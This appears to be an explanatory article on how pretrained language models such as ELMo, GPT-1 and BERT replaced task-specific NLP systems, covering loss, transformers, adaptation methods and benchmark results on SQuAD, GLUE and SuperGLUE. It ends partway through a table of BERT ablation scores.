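# Pretraining and adaptation in language AI: how it replaced task-specific training and what it means for forecasting capability

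## From one model per task to one pretrained model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, most often to the next word. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. Before about 2018, language models played a supporting role in language technology. A team that wanted software to answer questions, translate, or judge whether a review was favourable would design a network for that one task and train it on examples labelled by hand. This is called task-specific training. Much of AI research worked this way for two decades, according to *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an overview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Developers now do most of the training before they choose a task. In this stage, called pretraining,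 they train one large network to predict general text. They then adapt it to particular tasks.

### A question-answering system around 2017

Question answering is a good example of the older method because one dataset, *SQuAD*, dominated it. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers in the text. For a passage on precipitation, one question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Every answer is a stretch of the passage, so a system only has to pick where it starts and ends. SQuAD has 107,785 question-answer pairs. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) lists about 87,000 for training and 10,000 for development, and Rajpurkar and colleagues kept a further test set hidden. An earlier hand-written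 reading test, MCTest, had only 660 stories with four questions each, too few to train a sizeable network.

Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, built one of the best SQuAD systems of the period, BiDAF. It has six layers, each with its own job:

1. A small network turns the letters of each word into a vector, that is, a list of numbers.
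2. A lookup table supplies a second, fixed vector for each word.
3. An LSTM, a kind of network that reads text in order, runs over the passage and the question in both directions, so that each word's vector comes to reflect its neighbours.
4. An attention layer compares every passage word with every question word and works out which ones bear on each other.
5. More LSTM layers scan the passage again, now with the question's influence mixed in.
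6. An output layer gives each passage word a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it.

The model has about 2.6 million parameters and took roughly 20 hours to train on one graphics processor. On the hidden test it reached an F1 score of 77.3, a measure that gives partial credit for overlap with a human answer. Combining the answers of twelve separately trained copies raised the score to 81.1, compared with 86.8 for people. Seo and colleagues adapted the model to a different reading test, filling in a missing name in a news summary, by changing the output layer and keeping most of the design. They still had to train it on examples from that test.

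The lookup table in layer 2 was the only part that did not come from the labelled questions. It held GloVe vectors, which a separate program had computed from counts of how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. A rival method, word2vec, trains a shallow network to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) describes how these vectors had become the usual first layer of a deep language system by 2017. The task-specific systems therefore already contained a little pretraining. When Seo and colleagues removed the word vectors, F1 on the development questions fell from 77.3 to 66.8, the largest drop from any component they tried removing.

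But a fixed table holds only one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. "Good" and "bad" can end up with almost the same vector because they appear in the same kinds of sentence. The network had to learn everything else about English, including word order, negation and what a pronoun refers to, from roughly 90,000 questions about Wikipedia.

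Each new task required another dataset and often another model design. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, called the resulting systems "narrow experts" and noted that small changes in the input easily disrupted them. One remedy was to train a single network on many labelled tasks together. The two most ambitious attempts by then had used 10 and 17 pairings of a dataset with a training objective, and Radford and colleagues doubted that anyone could create datasets fast enough to take this approach much further.

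### What next-word prediction can teach

Pretraining avoids the labelling problem because the next word in the text serves as the label. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares it to autocomplete. The network takes in text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. It isn't obvious why this should produce anything beyond a good autocomplete. Three fragments of text help explain why: a review and a sum, both from Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models*, and a translation from the web pages on which Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2.

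- "I was laughing the entire time, the movie was ..."
- "3 + 8 + 4 = ..."
- "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", translated to English: ...

A network has to detect the writer's attitude to give "good" a higher probability than "bad" in the review. It has to add, or have memorised the sum, to put most of its probability on 15. The third fragment continues "Patented without government warranty", which is hard to predict without knowing some French. Nobody labelled these fragments as sentiment analysis, arithmetic and translation, but a network that can do those tasks will predict the text better than one that can't.

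That is an argument about what would help, and a network might instead rely on shallow cues, such as "laughing" tending to appear near "good". The cleanest evidence that real networks go further comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained an LSTM-type network for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. A cut-off on that unit's value alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, slightly better than a strong system trained on labels (91.9%) but short of the best (94.1%). Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text made the reviews positive or negative to match. The network did badly at judging how similar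 two image captions were, presumably because what a network learns in pretraining depends on the text, and captions look nothing like product reviews.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers newer evidence on sums and translation from inside a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway approximated the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. This differs from both recalling a memorised table and using the carrying method taught in schools. Requests for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, before the model put the answer into the language of the request. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after pretraining, so this result,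 unlike the review experiment, can't show which stage produced the mechanisms.

### Loss and perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by running it on text that they kept out of training. Models read and predict text in tokens, usually words or parts of words. For each position, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all positions:

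$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{correct token}_i)$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With some invented probabilities it goes like this:

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| I really | like | 1/2 | 0.69 |
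| I really like | chocolate | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The average, 1.39, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/2, the loss would be 1.16 and the perplexity about 3.2. Lower is better for both. Some authors call the loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity".

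A model's perplexity depends heavily on the text. The largest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 17.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles and 42.2 on a benchmark with shuffled sentences, which removes any context longer than a sentence. Comparing two models therefore requires the same text and the same unit, since loss per byte and loss per word are different quantities.

### LSTMs and transformers

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard network for language when Seo and colleagues built BiDAF. It is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a state that it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new token. Plain recurrent networks forget quickly because training passes an error signal back through the steps, and when each step multiplies the signal by a factor below one, almost none of it reaches steps far back. The LSTM adds gates that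 control what the state keeps and drops, which let it retain its memory "somewhat longer", according to the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). It still has to process tokens in order. The state at token 500 depends on the state at token 499, so computing it takes 500 consecutive steps, however many processors the machine has.

The transformer does away with the running state. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it on attention, which earlier networks such as BiDAF had used alongside recurrence. Each token's representation yields three vectors through learned multiplications: a query, a key and a value. The network takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, rescales the results, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values. With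 the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the sentence about the river, the representation of "bank" can put a large weight on "river", which resolves the ambiguity that a fixed word vector could not. Each layer runs several such operations in parallel, and the model stacks these layers.

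In that formula, the result for one token doesn't depend on the result for the previous token in the same layer, so a graphics processor can handle every position at once as one large matrix multiplication. During training the full text is already available, so the network can learn to predict every next token in a single pass, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each position, though it still generates new text one token at a time. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for 3.5 days on eight processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by about 2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The run took roughly $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, under a third of what the strongest competing system had used. This first transformer was a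 task-specific system, trained on 4.5 million pairs of translated sentences, but the design suited pretraining because the same hardware could now process far more text.

### Forms of adaptation

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with three more questions in the same style. Adaptation is anything done to a base model to make it perform tasks.

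The most cautious form is to use **frozen features**. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) pretrained an LSTM language model called ELMo, left its weights unchanged, and fed its internal outputs into existing task networks, including an improved BiDAF. In effect, they replaced the lookup table with word vectors that depend on the whole sentence. Each task still needed its own purpose-built network and labelled examples.

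**Fine-tuning** continues training the pretrained weights on examples of the target task. The task then needs at most a small output layer of its own, instead of a purpose-built network. Researchers tried this with recurrent networks in 2015, and BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, made it common practice. Fine-tuning still requires labelled examples and produces a separate modified copy of the model for each task.

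With **prompting**, the weights don't change. The user writes the task into the input, and the model's continuation is the answer. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way by giving it a document and a list of questions. Few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made famous, puts a few worked examples in the input first. In one experiment that Wei describes, GPT-3 did almost as well when the examples had random labels as with correct ones, so the examples may have conveyed the format more than the task. Larger models did respond to the labels, and followed them even when the experimenters had swapped positive and negative.

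**Instruction tuning** is fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks, each written as a request paired with a good response. One round prepares the model for many tasks, including ones not in the mixture, because the model learns to follow instructions in general.

In a **reinforcement learning stage**, the model learns from its own scored attempts rather than by imitating written responses. Training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Raschka notes that reinforcement learning with automatic checks drew most of the attention in 2025 and 2026. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

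### The forecasting problem

In late 2016, a forecaster could plot scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, to estimate when machines would match people on it. The best F1 rose from 51.0 for the dataset's own baseline in June to 70.3 for a neural network within about four months, and to the high 70s for single systems by December. The human score was 86.8. Translation needed a separate plot, because it was scored in BLEU and used different networks trained on different data. The two trends were not fully independent, since LSTMs, attention and word vectors spread from task to task, but a forecaster could still be badly wrong about translation and right about reading comprehension.

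When one pretrained model serves every task, the forecaster has to predict how fast that model will improve in general, and a mistake there skews the forecasts for all tasks in the same direction. Loss is the natural measure of general progress because it doesn't depend on choosing a task. Researchers have also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to a model's size, data and computing budget. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt loss as a common measure. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, included the company's loss figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

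A forecaster who knows a model's loss still doesn't know which tasks the model will be able to do, because loss is an average over everything in the text. Wei points out that when loss falls from 4 to 3, arithmetic may improve a great deal while grammar, already nearly perfect, barely changes. A large improvement on a rare task can also have almost no effect on the average. If one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic and the loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.5, the model goes from mostly wrong to mostly right on them, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00025. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from the tasks that a model fails today. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a task that one model fails every time may be one that its successor handles well, even if the developer changed nothing except to make everything five or ten times bigger.

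## Benchmark contests between pretrained and task-specific models

Between 2018 and 2020, pretrained models overtook the best task-specific systems on one public leaderboard after another, which did much to persuade researchers to adopt pretraining. On a leaderboard, each team runs its system on the same test questions and uploads the answers to a server, which scores them against an answer key. This allows systems to be compared however they were built.

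### ELMo and the task networks around it

ELMo, the source of the frozen features described earlier, consists of two LSTM language models. One reads a sentence from left to right and predicts each next word, while the other reads from right to left and predicts each previous word. Both have two layers. Peters and colleagues trained the pair on about 30 million sentences. For every word, ELMo produces three vectors: one computed from the word's letters alone, and one from each LSTM layer, with the outputs of the two directions joined end to end. The task network receives a weighted sum of them:

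$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j \, \mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ from layer $j$. The weights $s_j$ sum to one and $\gamma$ scales the result. Each task network learns its own values of $s_j$ and $\gamma$ from its labelled examples.

The weighting helps because the layers carry different information. A simple classifier identified a word's part of speech slightly more accurately from the first LSTM layer than from the second (97.3% against 96.8%), but the second layer was better for identifying which dictionary sense of a word was meant. The weighting improved task scores only modestly. On SQuAD's development questions, F1 was 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with only the top layer, and 85.2 with the learned weighting, so most of the gain came from using vectors that depend on context at all.

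Peters and colleagues added ELMo to six existing systems. The table gives accuracy for SNLI and SST-5 and F1 for the other tasks. All scores are for single systems rather than ensembles (groups of networks whose answers are combined).

| Task | Task network | Best earlier system | Network without ELMo | Network with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: find the answer in a passage | BiDAF with an extra attention layer | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
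| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | LSTMs with attention between the sentences | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Semantic roles: who did what to whom? | Eight LSTM layers in alternating directions | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Coreference: which phrases refer to the same thing? | LSTM that scores and links spans of text | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Named entities: find people, places and organisations | LSTM that scores whole sequences of tags | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
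| SST-5: rate a film review on five levels | LSTM classifier with attention | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

ELMo set a new record on all six benchmarks, but not always by much. It cut errors on SQuAD by a quarter, but on SNLI it beat the earlier record by only 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (0.17). Some of the earlier records also relied on pretraining. A previous system by Peters and colleagues that used language-model features held the named-entity record, and the SST-5 record used features from a translation network.

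As the second column of the table shows, each task kept its own network, and researchers had to work out where to add ELMo's vectors. Scores on SQuAD and SNLI were highest with the vectors at both the input and the output of the task's recurrent layer. For semantic role labeling, adding them only at the output gave a lower score than leaving ELMo out. In most cases, Peters and colleagues first trained ELMo for one pass on the task's own text, ignoring the labels, and then froze its weights. On SNLI, this reduced ELMo's perplexity from 72.1 to 16.8.

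### Fine-tuning the whole network: ULMFiT and GPT-1

Early attempts at fine-tuning worked poorly. A 2015 method by Dai and Le overfitted with 10,000 labelled examples and needed millions of documents of the same kind as the task's to do well. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, blamed the training recipe rather than the idea. If the weights change too fast, the network loses what it learned in pretraining, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. If they change too slowly, it takes a long time to train and ends up overfitting. Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

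1. Pretrain a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. Continue next-word training on the task's own text, without the labels, so that the network adjusts to (say) the style of film reviews. Each layer learns 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it, since the lower layers hold more general knowledge. The overall learning rate rises quickly over the first tenth of training and then falls slowly.
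3. Add two small layers that output a label, and train on the labelled examples. Only the last layer changes at first. One more layer joins it after each pass through the data, until the whole network is training.

Howard and Ruder tested their method, ULMFiT, on six datasets with the same network and nearly the same settings, and beat the best published result on each. ULMFiT made 18% to 24% fewer errors on three of them, including the IMDb film reviews, where the error rate fell from 5.9% to 4.6%. The reduction was 5% or less on two others, and the difference was not statistically significant on the smallest, TREC-6, a set of questions to sort by type. The 4.6% on IMDb came from averaging two models, one reading forwards and one backwards, while a single model had an error rate of 5.3%.

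The results with few labels were more striking. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT did as well on IMDb as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. With 50,000 unlabelled reviews added in the second stage, it matched one trained on 10,000. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, pretraining on Wikipedia cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7% on TREC-6, which has 5,500 examples, but only from 5.5% to 5.4% on a news dataset with 120,000. All six tasks, however, involved sorting a single piece of text into categories. Howard and Ruder thought question answering and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) might need new methods.

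OpenAI's GPT, now usually called GPT-1, handled such tasks later in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer transformer and pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books. The model works from left to right, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. Books suited next-token training because they have long stretches of connected text.

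Radford and colleagues avoided building a network for each task by rewriting the tasks as sequences of tokens. For entailment, the model receives the two sentences joined by a separator. For a multiple-choice question, it receives the passage, the question and one candidate answer at a time, and the candidates' scores are then compared. The only new weights are a small output layer and the vectors for the separators. During fine-tuning, the model trains on the task and continues to train on next-token prediction over the task's text, at half weight. Three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

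GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. The best accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5% on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on reading questions from school exams, even though the earlier record on the exam questions came from an ensemble of nine networks designed for the task. GPT-1 did worse than earlier models on sentiment, on one of the three paraphrase datasets, and on RTE, a small entailment dataset, where it scored 56.0% and an LSTM trained on several tasks together scored 61.7%.

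### BERT

A model that reads only from left to right is at a disadvantage when the whole text is available. In "the bank of the river", it has to represent "bank" before it reaches "river". But a model that uses context from both sides can't learn from ordinary next-word prediction, because the next word is already in its input. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) solved this by hiding some of the words and training the model to predict them.

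For each training sequence, BERT's pretraining procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the original token at every chosen position. A sequence of 512 tokens gives about 77 predictions: 61 at masks, 8 at random tokens and 8 at unchanged ones. The random and unchanged tokens are included because the mask symbol never appears during fine-tuning. Since any ordinary-looking word might be wrong, the model has to keep track of the context for every word, not just at the masks. The exact split made little difference to fine-tuned scores. BERT also learned to judge whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text or came from somewhere else.

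Devlin and colleagues trained two sizes of BERT on English Wikipedia and the same kind of books used to train GPT-1, 3.3 billion words in total. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, chosen to match GPT-1, and took four days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters and took four days on 64 chips.

Fine-tuning was cheap by comparison. Starting from the pretrained model, anyone could reproduce each result in the paper in at most an hour on a single cloud TPU, or a few hours on a graphics processor. Each task adds one output layer. SQuAD shows how little this is. BERT reads the question and passage as one sequence and produces a vector $T_i$ for each token. The new layer consists of a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, and the probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

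$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

with the same formula for the end. In BERT-Large each vector has 1,024 entries, so question answering requires 2,048 new numbers. BiDAF needed six specialised layers for the same job.

After some extra training on trivia questions, an ensemble of seven BERT models reached an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD's hidden test set. The previous leading ensemble had scored 91.7, already above the leaderboard's human score of 91.2, which had been revised up from 86.8. That ensemble had no up-to-date public description, so it is impossible to say how much pretraining it used. BERT's lead was much larger on SWAG, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. BERT-Large got 86.3%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-1 and 59.2% for a task-specific network with ELMo. But in named-entity recognition, BERT-Large scored 92.8, behind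 the 93.1 of a system with its own pretrained features.

### GLUE, task by task

The best place to compare all these models is GLUE, a collection of nine existing English datasets with a single leaderboard. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) deliberately included several small datasets, which they expected would eventually make it uncompetitive to train a separate model for each task without pretraining or other outside knowledge.

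Devlin and colleagues reported the following test scores, ordered here by number of labelled training examples. They left out the ninth dataset, WNLI, on which no system had scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

| Dataset and task | Training examples | LSTM with ELMo | Best earlier systems | GPT-1 | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: entailment | 392,000 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
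| QQP: duplicate questions | 363,000 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer? | 108,000 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2: sentiment | 67,000 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B: similarity of two sentences | 5,700 | 73.3 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC: paraphrase | 3,500 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
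| RTE: entailment | 2,500 | 56.8 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

(The averages also count a second MNLI test set, with text from other genres. Its scores are within about a point of the ones shown.)

Wang and colleagues built the LSTM with ELMo as a generic baseline and did not tune it for each task. Using frozen ELMo features, it scored 71.0, three points below the best earlier task-specific systems.

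The 74.0 score combines the best earlier result on each dataset rather than coming from one system. The MRPC score, for example, came from a 2013 method, the STS-B score from a competition ensemble, and the CoLA and QQP scores from a network that already used ELMo. A single GPT-1 recipe beat this composite by only 1.1 points, while BERT-Large beat it by 8.1 and was ahead on every dataset.

The table only partly supports the expectation that pretraining helps most where labels are scarce. BERT-Large gained 25.5 points over the earlier best on CoLA and 8.4 on RTE, but also 10.4 on QNLI, which has more than 100,000 examples. The average gain was 10.7 points on the four small datasets and 6.0 on the four large ones, but without CoLA the small-dataset average drops to 5.7. CoLA is also scored by a correlation, on which guessing scores zero, so its points are not equivalent to points of accuracy.

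GPT-1 fits the expectation even less well. It averaged 65.9 on the four small datasets, the same as the earlier best systems, because a large gain on CoLA offset losses on the other three. Its whole advantage came from the large datasets. The pattern changes with BERT-Large, which beat GPT-1 by an average of 10.7 points on the small datasets and 3.8 on the large ones. Pretraining could therefore make up for a lack of labels, but GPT-1's did so only on some tasks.

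BERT still needed many labeled examples to do well. RTE and MNLI are both entailment tasks, and people find them about equally hard, but BERT-Large scored 70.1 on RTE, which has far fewer labeled examples, and 86.7 on MNLI. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned BERT-Large on at most 500 examples per task. Its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, and its MNLI score fell from 86.7 to 61.8. A later model, fine-tuned on all the sentence-pair tasks together, raised the RTE score to 85.1, probably because it could learn entailment from MNLI's labels.

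### Passing the human baselines

GLUE's official score includes WNLI, so it is a little lower than the averages above. The score rose from 70.0 at launch in April 2018 to 72.8 with GPT-1, 80.5 with BERT and 83.9 by late May 2019. That month Nangia and Bowman published an estimate of 87.1 for human performance. By early July a pretrained transformer called XLNet had reached 88.4.

The crowdworkers in this comparison saw brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test questions per task and called the result a conservative estimate of human performance. On Quora's duplicate questions, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions that matched the dataset's labels, and suspected that BERT had learned the labelling conventions from its 364,000 training examples.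 On questions where all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, although selecting questions this way also favours the workers.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE* because models had little room left to improve on GLUE. They tested BERT on the candidate tasks and dropped those that were too easy for it, which partly explains the large human lead. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with additional training on related datasets, against 89.8 for people. On the Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT got 64.3%, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer, while people got 100%. Wang and colleagues wrote, "We believe these gaps will be challenging to close."

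The gap in the average closed in about 19 months. Google's T5 reached 89.3, and on 29 December 2020 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9. *DeBERTa* (2020) attributes the final increase to a larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters. That version scored 95.9% on the Winograd schemas. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark's designers would have expected slower progress, even though the designers knew the field well and had just seen models pass the human baseline on GLUE.

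The claim that DeBERTa had passed people was weaker than its average SuperGLUE score suggests. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task, and DeBERTa was ahead on three tasks and behind on five. It led by 9 points on one reading task, MultiRC, without which people would have been ahead by 1.2 points on average. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) rescaled each task so that the human score was 1, included SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, and took a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single large lead. On this measure DeBERTa scored 0.987, slightly below the human score.

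The human scores were also rough. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that SuperGLUE's creators estimated several of them from 100 random test questions per task. If people's true accuracy on a task is 90%, such an estimate has a standard error of 3 points, so a difference of 0.1 in the average is meaningless. A safer conclusion is that models went from about 20 points behind crowdworkers to roughly level with them in a year and a half.

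### Shortcuts in the datasets

A model can score well on these tests without having the skill they are supposed to measure. To build SNLI and MNLI, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote others that had to be true, might be true or could not be true given the original. They fell into habits, such as using "nobody" or "not" in contradictions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the sentence the worker had written, which should have made the task impossible. The classifier still chose the right label 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MNLI, compared with about a third for guessing.

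McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a different shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In MNLI, when all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the second usually follows from the first. Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, did well on MNLI's own test, but on the HANS pairs where the rule fails, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

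These results are a serious problem for the claim that models matched people at understanding language. They are less of a problem for the claim that pretraining beat task-specific training, because the task-specific models learned from the same flawed datasets. McCoy and colleagues found that task-specific networks also failed on HANS. Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar mistake in GLUE's LSTM baselines with attention, which tended to treat deleted words as a sign of entailment. That rule fails on a pair like "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird".

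If pretrained models led because they exploited shortcuts more than the specialists did, they should lose more accuracy when the text changes. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained models on one source of text and tested them on another, for instance training on short reviews by film critics and testing on long reviews by the public. Across seven datasets, pretrained transformers lost much less accuracy than LSTMs, convolutional networks and models based on word counts. Larger models were not always more robust, but more varied pretraining text helped. These findings are compatible with the HANS result, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested ordinary changes of source, whereas HANS consists of sentences designed to make particular shortcuts fail.

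Experts wrote the sentence pairs in GLUE's diagnostic set to test points such as negation and quantifiers. When Wang and colleagues ran classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair, accuracy was 33% to 36%, about the same as guessing, so this set at least lacks the flaw that Gururangan and colleagues had found. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 1, the best model in mid-2019 scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80. SuperGLUE kept a simplified version of the set, on which BERT scored 0.23 and people 0.77. In figures from *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, DeBERTa had 87% of the human score. Some of the improvement on the leaderboards was therefore real, though models remained further behind people on this set than on the main tasks.

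### Several changes at once

The leaderboards show that by 2019 the best way to build a language system was to fine-tune a large pretrained transformer. They can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining, because the winning systems also differed from the lower-scoring ones in several other ways.

| System | Network | Parameters | Text used in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | LSTM with attention | 2.6 million | None beyond its word vectors |
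| GPT-1 | Left-to-right transformer | About 110 million | 0.8 billion words |
| BERT-Base | Transformer reading both ways | 110 million | 3.3 billion words |
| BERT-Large | Transformer reading both ways | 340 million | 3.3 billion words |

BERT-Large had about 130 times as many parameters as BiDAF. A fair test of pretraining would compare BERT-Large with a transformer of the same size trained only on SQuAD's questions, but the published entries that Devlin and colleagues listed included no such system. Wang and colleagues attributed the progress on GLUE to larger models, more computing power, more data, better network designs and richer use of context, but did not try to estimate how much each contributed.

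GPT-1 and BERT-Base are the closest match because they are the same size and have nearly the same design. BERT-Base scored 4.5 points higher on GLUE. It read in both directions, but it also had four times as much pretraining text and larger training batches, and Devlin and colleagues chose its learning rate separately for each task. The additional text came from Wikipedia, as did the passages in SQuAD and QNLI. Nangia and Bowman suggested that this overlap partly explained why BERT did so well on QNLI even with 500 labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues attributed most of the gain to reading in both directions and to the new pretraining tasks, based on ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) rather than the leaderboard scores.

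The reason GLUE scores rose mattered more to a forecaster in 2019 than how the models ranked. If most of the rise came from reading text in both directions, later models could not repeat it, but if it came from larger models and more data, companies could get further gains by spending more.

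## Controlled experiments on what produced the gains

A controlled experiment changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. Researchers have varied five things this way: whether the model is pretrained, the type of network, the pretraining objective (what the model has to predict), the text, and the size. Many of these experiments appeared in the same papers that reported the leaderboard records.

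### Learning from fewer labels

Peters and colleagues trained the same networks for entailment and semantic role labelling with and without ELMo's vectors, using from 100% down to 0.1% of the labelled data. ELMo helped most when labels were scarce. In semantic role labelling, the network with ELMo scored about as well with 1% of the training set as the network without it did with 10%. The network without ELMo also needed 486 passes through the data to reach its best development score, which the network with ELMo exceeded after 10.

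Comparing the same task network with and without ELMo isolates the effect of pretraining better than a leaderboard does. But ELMo is itself a large network, so adding it also makes the system bigger.

### Reading direction and size in BERT

BERT-Base and GPT-1 were the same size, and BERT-Base led by 4.5 points on GLUE. To find out why, Devlin and colleagues pretrained altered versions of BERT-Base on the same text and fine-tuned them in the same way. One version dropped the task of judging whether two passages were consecutive. Another also read from left to right and predicted the next word, which made it close to a GPT-1 with BERT's data. These are scores on development questions:

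| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| No next-sentence task | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Also left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Also left to right, with a new two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

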